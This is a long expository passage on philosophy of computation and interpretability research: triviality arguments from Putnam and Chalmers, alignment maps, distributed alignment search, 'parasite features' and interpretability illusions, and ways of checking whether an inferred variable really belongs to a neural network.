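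Chalmers then shows that his stricter condition is still too easy to meet for automata without inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock, which steps through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings provide physical states for the automaton states that did not occur in the actual run. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

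Putnam's second result covers automata with inputs and outputs. He claims that a system implements such an automaton if it gives the right outputs for the inputs. Chalmers finds the same gap, since the construction covers only the inputs the system actually received. He again fills it by giving the system a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs 0 for every number. A second program checks whether each number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the simple machine also keeps a list of its inputs and has a dial, it implements the second program without testing whether any number is prime. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it for automata of this kind.

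His solution is to use combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values and the next value of each item can depend on the current values of the others. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a separate physical part for each item and behaves correctly for every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice. The equality circuit has this kind of structure, because B1 and B2 can vary separately.

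### Why the reply does not stop the theorem

The theorem is very similar to Putnam's second result, but it also covers algorithms with separate parts. It applies only to networks that already give the right answers, so it does not imply that a rock runs anything. It replaces Chalmers's input memory with the assumption that different inputs never share a state, so each state identifies the input. It does not need a dial because it considers only values that come from real inputs.

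The theorem's maps also support claims about what would happen if a variable were changed. In the network that copied x1 and x2, the roundabout algorithm predicted the right answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. The map gives B its own coordinate, so the analyst can change B and keep the rest of the description the same. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

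Chalmers had noticed a gap of this kind in his own account. If every part of a system keeps a complete record of the previous states of all the parts, then each part contains enough information for us to assign it whatever value the automaton requires. He did not think any real system could work this way, because with three parts the records would triple in length at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps.

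The proof of the theorem uses much the same trick, giving every coordinate a code number for the whole layer. But the code is a real number with unlimited digits, so a single coordinate can hold the complete record without the network growing. The exact maps in the proof are unrealistic because computers store only a limited number of digits. Even so, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that gave near-perfect scores to algorithms they knew to be wrong.

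Chalmers also requires each part of the automaton to occupy its own physical region. This would exclude the theorem's maps, because their coordinates can depend on every neuron in a layer. But it would also exclude most of what researchers have found with distributed alignment search, as well as the 20-degree rotation in the "and" network, where both hidden units carry a mixture of p and q. Chalmers suspected that the condition was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a variable's value from place to place while a program runs. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out what that would mean.

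Excluding the wall and the rock would still leave some systems running more than one program. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the theories designed to block Putnam's and Searle's arguments still allow a single physical system to implement several complex automata at the same time.

### Does this circuit compare the faces?

The circuit with D1 and D2, which Geiger and colleagues call M\*, is a small example of what such a map does to the meaning of a variable. D1 records whether the shapes match, and D2 holds the final answer, which C copies. The analyst uses D1 as B1 and defines B2 as XNOR(D1, D2). B2 is then 1 exactly when the faces match, because comparing the final answer with the shape judgement recovers the face judgement.

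In the original circuit, the experimenter sets B1 to 0 by replacing one rule with a constant. In M\* she has to make two changes. She sets D1 to 0, and she also has to change D2 so that B2 still records whether the faces match. That requires XNOR(0, D2) to equal XNOR(A3, A4). Since XNOR with 0 reverses a value, D2 has to be the reverse of XNOR(A3, A4), which is XOR(A3, A4). The other interventions work out in a similar way:

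| Intervention on the original circuit | New rule for D1 in M\* | New rule for D2 in M\* |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | XOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B2 to 0 | no change | XOR(A1, A2) |
| Set B2 to 1 | no change | XNOR(A1, A2) |

For the input (1,0,1,1), where the shapes differ and the faces match, both circuits output "no". If the experimenter sets B2 to 0, the original circuit computes XNOR(0, 0) = 1. In M\*, D2 becomes XOR(1, 0) = 1 and C copies it, so both circuits now output "yes". They also agree for every other input and intervention.

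It does not follow that M\* represents whether the faces match. D1 and D2 together contain that information, but nothing in the circuit combines them, and C does not use D1. When the experimenter "sets B2 to 1", she actually makes the final answer depend only on the shapes.

Geiger and colleagues see a sense in which M\* does represent such relations, and they discuss it for the first pair. When the shapes already match, the operation that sets B1 to 1 does not change how the circuit behaves, so we could say the circuit is already in the state the operation would produce. The same is true of B2 when the faces match.

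But this is a very weak test. If the faces match, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the shapes match, so making the answer depend only on the shapes cannot change it. This holds for any system that solves the puzzle, including one that looks up the answer in a list of 16.

The two circuits respond differently to a fault. On the input (1,0,1,1), D1 and D2 are both 0, so B2 is 1. If a fault switches D1 to 1, B2 becomes XNOR(1, 0) = 0. A fault in the judgement about the shapes has changed the supposed judgement about the faces, yet the answer is still "no". In the original circuit, the same fault in B1 would leave B2 unchanged and change the answer to "yes". So no state in M\* tracks the faces independently of the shapes. The analyst gets B2 by calculating XNOR(D1, D2) herself.

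### Interventions that count because they work

The analyst of M\* accepts a change to D2 as "setting B2" because the change has the effect that setting B2 should have. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that choosing interventions this way can make a causal model impossible to refute.

They illustrate it with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, which makes B equal to 5 and leaves A's usual distribution unchanged, and she takes this as proof of her model. But she would have rejected any other result, so the experiment would have "confirmed" her model even if B caused A.

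Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention, then every model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. They also show that four reasonable-sounding requirements together lead to this rule for any action that changes the data:

- An action that has the same effects as an intervention counts as that intervention.
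- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count.

Researchers therefore have to give up at least one requirement to make the model testable. They could, for example, count only the simplest way of bringing about a change, or insist that every intervention make its variable independent of that variable's usual causes.

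The choice of what counts as an intervention on a variable can determine whether a model is true. In one of their examples, a heart-disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. A simpler model that includes only total cholesterol fits the ordinary data and predicts that one extra unit will raise the score by 0.5. If an experimenter adds one unit of LDL, total cholesterol rises by one unit but the score rises by 2. If this counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the model has to be rejected. Sofia's rule doesn't count it as one, so the result is not evidence against the model.

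An unrestricted alignment map can work like Sofia's rule. The map determines which changes to a hidden state count as setting B2, and in the proof of the theorem, the edited states are ones that lead the network to give the predicted answer. Jørgensen and colleagues consider neural networks a special case because nobody disputes what it means to intervene on a single neuron. The network's builders also know which neurons affect which others. This settles what the interventions on neurons are, but the analyst still has to decide which of them count as interventions on B2.

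In practice, the analyst can guard against this objection by fixing the map before she tests it on new swaps. The prediction can then fail, as it did when Sutter and colleagues tried their maps for an untrained language model on new names. But Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a failed prediction does not show whether the model or the choice of interventions is at fault. The analyst can therefore keep her algorithm and look for another map.

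### Three ways to keep content out of it

Geiger and colleagues prefer a minimal notion of implementation and a stricter standard for explanation. On this view, M\* implements the original circuit because an experimenter can change one variable without disturbing the others. But researchers usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and may have only a rough idea of what the task includes. They want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. An algorithm that doesn't help with any of this explains very little, even if the system implements it.

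Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every system implements every computational model, it may still be informative to say that a system implements a particular one, because what we say about computation is relative to a context. This avoids a difficult argument about the word "implement", but if every system does implement every model, implementation alone cannot justify the claim that a state represents matching faces. The explanation has to justify it. Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want it, so whether B2 is about faces could also depend partly on those goals and that knowledge.

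Another approach, which Geiger and colleagues associate with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is to allow only natural groupings of physical states. This seems to give the right result for M\*, where B2 = 1 covers two joint states of D1 and D2, (0,0) and (1,1), that differ in both parts and lead to opposite answers.

But "natural" is hard to define without excluding good cases. In the hand-built network, B2 = 0 covers (1,0) and (0,1), the two states u3 and u4 can take when the expressions differ. These states are about 1.41 apart, but each is 1 away from (0,0), the state for matching faces. If we grouped states by distance, we would reject a network that does compare the faces. Grouping (1,0) with (0,1) makes sense because both have the same effect on later units, which is a fact about the network's causal structure and not about how similar the states are. Chalmers doubted that anyone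 could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would answer the objection.

Gualtiero Piccinini's approach, the third, is to identify computations by their mechanisms. According to Ma and Kanai's summary, a state's role in the mechanism determines which computational state it is, and an observer's label makes no difference. Piccinini also requires that the mechanism have the function of computing, as the heart has the function of pumping blood. M\* has parts that compute D1, D2 and C but no part that compares the faces, so this account gives a clear reason to deny that M\* runs the original algorithm.

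The account is harder to apply to a trained network, where a variable may be spread over a whole layer. Neurons are obvious parts, but if a rotated subspace can also be a part, we need to know which subspaces qualify. Ma and Kanai say that the choice should depend on whether the predicted effects appear under intervention, and that it should also have theoretical reasons behind it. If the maps are unrestricted, we can always find one under which the predicted effects appear, so the choice has to rest almost entirely on the theoretical reasons. The account is also not meant to settle whether B2 is about faces or shapes. It identifies computations without using content, so the content has to come from somewhere else.

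### Can content choose the algorithm?

Other philosophers use representational content to select the computation. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that a physical system computes only if some of its states represent something, and that its input-output function must preserve relations among the things represented. On his view, if a system implements several automata, what its states represent determines which one counts as its computation. He gives the simple example of a voltage gate that could compute "and" or "or". Mark Sprevak also gives content a role in identifying computations, and Michael Rescorla does so for many of the computations that matter in cognitive science.

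For M\*, this would mean finding out whether the circuit represents the relation between the faces. If it does, we credit it with the original algorithm, and if it represents only the shapes and the final answer, we do not. But Geiger and colleagues derive the content of an inner state from its causal role, and they identify that role by finding the algorithm that the system implements. Combining this with the view that content selects the algorithm produces a circle:

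1. B2 represents matching faces because of its role in the original algorithm.
2. B2 has that role only if the original algorithm is the right description of M\*.
3. The original algorithm is the right description only if M\* represents whether the faces match.

Someone who assumes that M\* represents the relation between the faces will choose the original algorithm, which then supports the assumption. Someone who assumes that it doesn't will choose the description with D1 and D2, which supports that assumption just as well, so neither has a reason that the other should accept.

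The lack of a non-circular definition might not trouble Rescorla. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), he treats physical realisation as a basic concept that we can clarify without defining it in other terms, and he expects the same of most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge. That is reasonable for a theory of implementation, but an analyst choosing between two descriptions of M\* still needs evidence that doesn't assume the answer.

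The best reply is that the meanings of the inputs and outputs do not depend on which algorithm runs inside, so the reasoning is not circular. The puzzle's inputs stand for shapes and faces because of how someone prepared the data or, for a child, because of how she perceives the pictures. The analyst can start from these meanings, look for an algorithm that connects the inputs to the outputs, and work out the content of the inner states from their roles in it. This reply also fits Shagrir's account, which compares the system's input-output function with relations in the world.

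The reply removes the circularity and settles some questions. It determines whether B2 would concern faces, shapes or coins, and it can determine whether Shagrir's gate computes "and" or "or" if we know what its voltages stand for. But M\* and the original circuit have the same inputs and outputs with the same meanings, and their outputs match for all 16 inputs. The same is true of all the algorithms that the theorem allows for a given network, so boundary content cannot favour one of them over another. To choose between them, the analyst needs a reason to prefer some alignment maps to others, or a source of content for inner states that does not depend on the algorithm.

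## Is a label safe when only linear maps are allowed?

Labels are still not safe when the analyst can use only linear maps, although the theorem on unrestricted maps no longer applies. A linear map can connect a property that a network detects to an output that the property never influences. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues use such maps to make a language model appear to choose between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is a man or a woman.

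### Why linear maps block the general theorem

Researchers usually justify allowing only linear maps by citing the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues define as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents). If the hypothesis is true, each variable has its own directions, and distributed alignment search (DAS) only has to find them.

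Suppose the analyst reserves one coordinate of the new description for a variable. Under a linear map, an interchange intervention then has a simple form:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

The reading direction r is a row of the map's matrix, and r · (h_source − h_base) measures the difference between source and base along r. The writing direction w is a column of the inverse matrix. Every swap moves the state along w, by an amount proportional to that difference. The proof of the general theorem relies on a much less constrained map, which sends each edited description to its own hand-picked state. A rotation is even more restricted than other linear maps, because r and w are the same direction.

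### How well does the hypothesis hold up?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties for which researchers have found linear directions, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. Strengthening one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet made it write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Whether a code looks linear can depend on the label the analyst tries. One of the survey's examples is a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The network had a linear code for the board, but researchers could find it only with the second pair of values.

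The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, on which some do. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. The strong version already has counterexamples, and the clearest is the "onion" code in the small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as the size of a vector. A toy version with two symbols shows why linear maps fail there. Let "a" point along the first axis and "b" along the second, give the first symbol in a sequence size 1 and the second size 0.1, and add the two vectors:

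| Sequence | Hidden state | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | (0, 1.1) | b |
| b, a | (0.1, 1) | a |
| a, b | (1, 0.1) | b |
| a, a | (1.1, 0) | a |

All four states lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it: b, a, b, a. So no linear reading can separate the a's from the b's. The state still contains the second symbol, since all four states are different.

Circular codes are a milder exception. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days furthest apart although they are neighbours, and starting on another day only separates a different pair of neighbours. But a circle fits in a plane, and a linear map can assign a whole plane to one variable. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, eight-dimensional linear subspaces were enough to swap the starting month or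 weekday with more than 95% success.

Numbers have a helical code. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), three mid-sized language models place whole numbers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and swapping activations confirms that the models use it to add and subtract. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a simple helix that separates reading a value from changing it:

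φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t)

A linear probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate, but no single vector advances t by π everywhere on the curve. Moving from t = 0 to t = π requires adding (π, −2, 0), while moving from t = π to t = 2π requires adding (π, 2, 0).

Researchers found many more curved codes in 2026. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a curve that a language model uses to count the characters in a line of text, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* reports that language models represent the positions of stars on a sphere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds curved codes for many concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, and reports that moving along these codes changes the model's outputs smoothly.

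*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of changing a value in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order when the state was moved along a fitted curve from one weekday to another, but jumped between non-adjacent days when the state was moved in a straight line. For questions about people's ages, distance along the curve correlated at 0.999 with the change in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance.

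A smooth curve can also suggest values that the network doesn't have. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle stand for times of day. At an early layer, moving the state round the circle changed the model's behaviour in seven steps, with little change near each day. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle, and moving the state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. It would therefore be wrong to label a point between Monday and Tuesday "late on Monday". The curve includes such points because the researchers drew it through seven averages, one for each day.

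Most of these discoveries are evidence against representing each concept by a single direction. They are less of a problem for DAS, which can copy a subspace of several dimensions that contains the whole curve. Linear subspaces fail completely only for a code like the onion, and the survey's example of one comes from small recurrent networks. Linear maps may therefore find most of what language models store, but they can also find things that the models do not use.

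### How gender can appear to control a verb

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender, so a competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Sutter and colleagues invented a rule based on gender instead, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

A hidden state with two coordinates shows how an ordinary model can seem to follow this rule. The first coordinate is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later unit uses it. The second coordinate is −2 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one, and the network outputs "are" if this coordinate is positive. "The man" is (−1, −2), "the woman" is (1, −2) and "the women" is (1, 2).

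The analyst picks a linear map that keeps the gender coordinate g and replaces the number coordinate n with n − 2g. In the new coordinates, "the man" is (−1, 0) and "the woman" is (1, −4). She copies the first coordinate from "the woman" into "the man", which gives (1, 0). Converting back adds twice the gender coordinate to the second coordinate, so the edited state is (1, 2) and the network outputs "are".

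The network produced "is" in both original runs. An analyst who saw only the swap would conclude that a feminine subject had caused a plural verb, although the network never uses gender to choose a verb.

Sutter and colleagues explain such cases by separating a feature's input side from its output side. The input side is the rule that determines the feature's value from the input, here whether the subject is feminine. The output side is the effect of that value on the answer, here whether the verb is plural. A discriminative direction separates the network's states for the two input values. Pushing the state along a steering direction changes the output predictably. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction.

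In the earlier example with two faces, the flexible map had to do the comparison itself. Here the network itself detects gender and has a direction that controls the verb. The map adds only the connection between them, and a linear map is enough for that.

### When does such a map exist?

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists under three assumptions:

- There is a steering direction. Beyond a distance T on one side of the midpoint the network gives one output, and beyond T on the other side it gives the other.
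- There is a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, each at least a distance D away.
- The classes are compact enough for a swap to change the output when it should and leave it alone when it should not. The two directions must also not be parallel.

The third assumption concerns how strongly the map amplifies differences. Let m be the distance a swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. A swap between classes covers a difference of at least 2D, and it has to carry even the most distant state, at distance M from the midpoint, past the opposite threshold. A swap within a class covers a difference of at most S, and it must not cross a threshold, the nearest of which is a distance E away. So m has to satisfy

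(M + T) / 2D < m < E / S

and the third assumption is that the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side. In the toy example, all masculine subjects share one gender value, so S is zero and there is no upper limit. The map used m = 2.

None of this requires the two directions to be related. The proof does assume that the network already gives the algorithm's answer without intervention. The invented gender rule fails this condition, since "the woman" still leads to "is". An experiment on that rule can therefore show only that swaps between genders shift the verb as the rule predicts.

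Rotations are harder to misuse because they cannot amplify. In the toy example, the best rotation is by 45 degrees. It moves "the man" from (−1, −2) to (0, −1), and the network still writes "is". If the network had stored gender as −3 and 3, the same rotation would have moved the state to (0, 1) and produced "are". The theorem for rotations therefore requires D to be greater than M + T, a wider separation between the two classes than the linear theorem requires. It also limits how much states of the same class may vary along both directions. A network can still meet these stricter conditions.

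### Gender, carrying and sentiment in real models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer and then applies a second linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, to two of the new coordinates. The experimenter swaps one of these two coordinates.

They first tried the invented gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with one billion parameters. They fitted each map on 400 pairs of sentences, tested it on 50 new ones, and intervened at the last token of the subject. The maps shifted the choice of verb strongly across layers, and more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12. Rotations may have found parasite features there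 too, but Sutter and colleagues leave that open.

Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone, but the second experiment used a variable that researchers had proposed. A schoolchild adding 27 and 64 first adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens column. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models may have a "carry the one" variable too. If a model does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

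In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations failed to isolate the carry-the-one variable. Slightly more flexible maps succeeded, most clearly at layer 20. An analyst relying only on interchange-intervention accuracy could have reported that the model carries the one.

To check, Sutter and colleagues plotted what they call an intervention landscape. They moved the states of test prompts to points all over the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. For both gender and carrying, the ordinary prompts formed two clusters inside a zone where the output stayed the same. The clusters were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the output changed along the other, perpendicular diagonal.

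For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map to genuine number agreement, as in "key" and "keys". The singular subjects lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and the plural subjects in the region where it writes plural verbs. The direction from one cluster to the other was also the direction that changed the verb. The perpendicular pattern therefore does not come from the choice of map or how it was plotted.

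Next, they removed the two-dimensional plane for carrying from the model's state and let it do ordinary sums:

| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the "carry" plane | 98.8% |
| Remove a random plane (average of 10) | 99.12% |

The drop of 0.3 points is somewhat larger than the variation between random removals (0.13), so the plane may contribute a little. But a model that relied on the plane to carry should have failed on many sums, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. By contrast, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the three main dimensions of a model's character count greatly increased its errors in breaking lines, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

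The most convincing evidence comes from changing the effect that the map had to produce. Carrying is naturally connected with ten, but not with three. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found maps that used the carry distinction to change answers by any chosen number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% success. A map could turn 91 into 88, for example, just as it could turn 91 into 81. We learn very little from the score for ten if the same method scores almost as well for all these other numbers.

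They also constructed a case in which Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether their sentiment was positive or negative. The judgement should depend on the adjectives, but the researchers fitted a map that made it depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. On sentences with new words, swaps between the two categories made the target label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

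These results show that this plane is poor evidence that Llama-3.1-8B has a carry variable. The model could still have one elsewhere, or store it in a form that linear maps miss.

### What the name "gender" leaves out

In the Pythia experiment, the variable detects gender, but its effect is to make the verb singular or plural. An analyst who calls the whole variable "gender" wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, and one who calls it "number" wrongly suggests that it detects whether the subject is plural. For genuine agreement, "number" describes both what the variable detects and what it does, because the network uses the number it detects in the subject to choose the number of the verb.

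A high score does not justify giving both sides the same name. If an inner state gets its content from its causal role, as Geiger and colleagues hold, the parasite feature seems to have content, because it depends on gender and affects the verb. But the information passes from one side to the other in the map, not in the network's ordinary running.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for distinguishing probes, which read a property, from steering vectors, which write one. Both are lists of numbers, but they respond differently to a change of units. Suppose one activation is doubled and the later weights that use it are halved, so that the network behaves exactly as before. To have the same effect, a steering vector must be twice as large in that coordinate, while a probe's weight must be half as large. Whether the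 two point in the same direction therefore depends on the units.

DAS with rotations uses the same direction for reading and writing, but this doesn't guarantee that the variable does what its name suggests. The shared direction can be a mixture of a reading direction and a different writing direction. In the toy example, the 45-degree direction reads some gender and writes some number.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

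The worry is older than parasite features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two perpendicular directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction has different values for the two inputs but doesn't affect the output. The dormant direction can affect the output but ordinarily has the same value for both inputs. Swapping along v uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one. If the disconnected coordinate is −1 in the base and 1 in the source, and the dormant coordinate is 0 in both, the swap moves the base from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which activates the dormant direction even though neither input does.

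Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model, on the task with sentences about who gave something to whom. DAS found a direction inside a block of neurons that seemed to record which name came first, although earlier work had found that this block contributed very little to the answer. They found the same effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This effect could explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing a layer that does not store it.

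On a more charitable reading, both directions represent the variable and their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every such block between two communicating parts of a model would need a cancelling pair. In the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, they also found a genuine direction for the order of the names, and they argue that searches there are less prone to the illusion. However, Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in the residual stream too.

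In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied, according to Sutter and colleagues' summary, that a direction can be faithful even if later layers do not use part of it. Suppose a network stores a singular subject as (−1, −1) and a plural one as (1, 1), and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. The direction that best describes the stored variable includes both coordinates, although the first does not affect the output. Copying the activation along this direction still copies the stored information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

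This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a variable just because it has a disconnected part. It does not defend the gender variable, because the objection to that variable is that the network never connects gender with the verb. Parasite features also don't need a disconnected direction. For example, a model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but ignore it when choosing a verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

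### Can unnatural states give the false link away?

If a swap activates a dormant direction, it puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods, including DAS, often produce such states. For example, suppose the states for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

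Such divergence is harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim. An unusual state may not matter if the claim is only that a layer affects the answer, but it can undermine a claim about how a particular part of the network works.

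Distance from ordinary states is a poor warning sign that a successful intervention is misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying those interventions, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading successes were, if anything, closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones.

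When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more easily detectable pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on that task came mainly through those pathways. Optimisation favours anything that produces the right output, including a hidden pathway.

They also examined unmodified models. The results bear on how common the illusion is, a second point that Wu and his co-authors disputed. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement did, but only after the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. Hidden pathways of this kind therefore seem rare in the smaller models under normal use.

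This is less reassuring about parasite features. In the toy example, the swap moved "the man" to (1, 2), which is exactly the state for "the women". That state is ordinary and every later neuron stays within its normal range, so only someone who knows the input was "the man" can see the mistake.

### Who decides that two things are unrelated?

The definition of a parasite feature requires the discriminative and steering directions to be causally unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two conditions that they think are usually sufficient, though not necessary. The first is that the directions concern conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features of the training data. The second is that the directions do not interact in the model's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction does not shift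 the point at which the steering direction changes the output.

The first condition relies on prior judgement. An English speaker knows that a subject's gender does not affect the number of its verb. In Standard Arabic, plural nouns for things normally take feminine singular agreement, so an analyst of an Arabic model could not treat gender and number as unrelated. The sentiment example is less certain even in English. If people review restaurants more harshly than concerts, a model might reasonably treat the subject of a review as weak evidence about its sentiment.

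An experimenter can test the second condition without naming either direction. In the toy network, she can set the first coordinate to any value and see that the verb never changes. In a real network, though, two directions may interact while another part of the model cancels the interaction. They would then fail this condition even though the model keeps them separate in practice.

Evidence can justify rejecting a variable that makes sense conceptually, as with the carry variable. Carrying and adding ten belong together in arithmetic, so the first condition gives no reason to doubt the variable. Sutter and colleagues rejected it because of the landscape, the harmless removal, and the maps that changed answers by numbers other than ten.

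The analyst still uses her own judgement earlier, when she decides what to test. She sorts the inputs into "carry" and "no carry", and she decides that a change of ten in the answer counts as the effect of carrying. She can then test by experiment whether the network connects this distinction between inputs to that change in the answer, but she knows from arithmetic, not from the experiments, that both belong under the name "carry".

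## What further evidence could show that a variable belongs to the network?

Llama-3.1-8B could still add after researchers removed the plane that supposedly held its "carry" variable. This result was better evidence about whether the variable belongs to the network than the high score from swaps. Researchers have proposed several other safeguards, each adding a requirement that a false variable is less likely to meet. Most constrain the mapping between the network and the high-level model. Some can also provide evidence against a label by showing that a variable does not follow the property the label names. None can establish whether the inputs represent faces or shapes, because every measurement would be the same under either reading.

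### How complicated may the map be?

Researchers first looked for a limit in work on probes, which can also learn a task themselves if they are complex enough. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. The experimenter gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network cannot have learned them, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with high selectivity, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task.

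Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. The best strategy for a control task is to look up each word's label in the training data and, for new words, guess the most common label. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it.

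They also asked what a probe should measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a network's state R carries about a property T, such as a word's part of speech, the quantity is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the information the state carries about the property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this difference, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, the analyst should always use the best probe she can train, however complicated.

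If no two sentences produce the same states, the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about the network, an awkward conclusion that Pimentel and colleagues accept. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps relies on much the same premise, that different inputs never share a state. In both cases, the states keep all the information in the input, and an unlimited probe or map can turn it into whatever the analyst is looking for.

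A simple probe may instead measure how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but did not offer one. Their experiments illustrate why one is needed. In theory, BERT's states must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. But the measured information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, because the probes could not extract everything from a limited amount of data.

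Two other proposals from 2020 include the probe's complexity in the measurement. Pareto probing plots the accuracy of many probes against their complexity and keeps those that no other probe beats on both measures. Description-length probing counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the network's states, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

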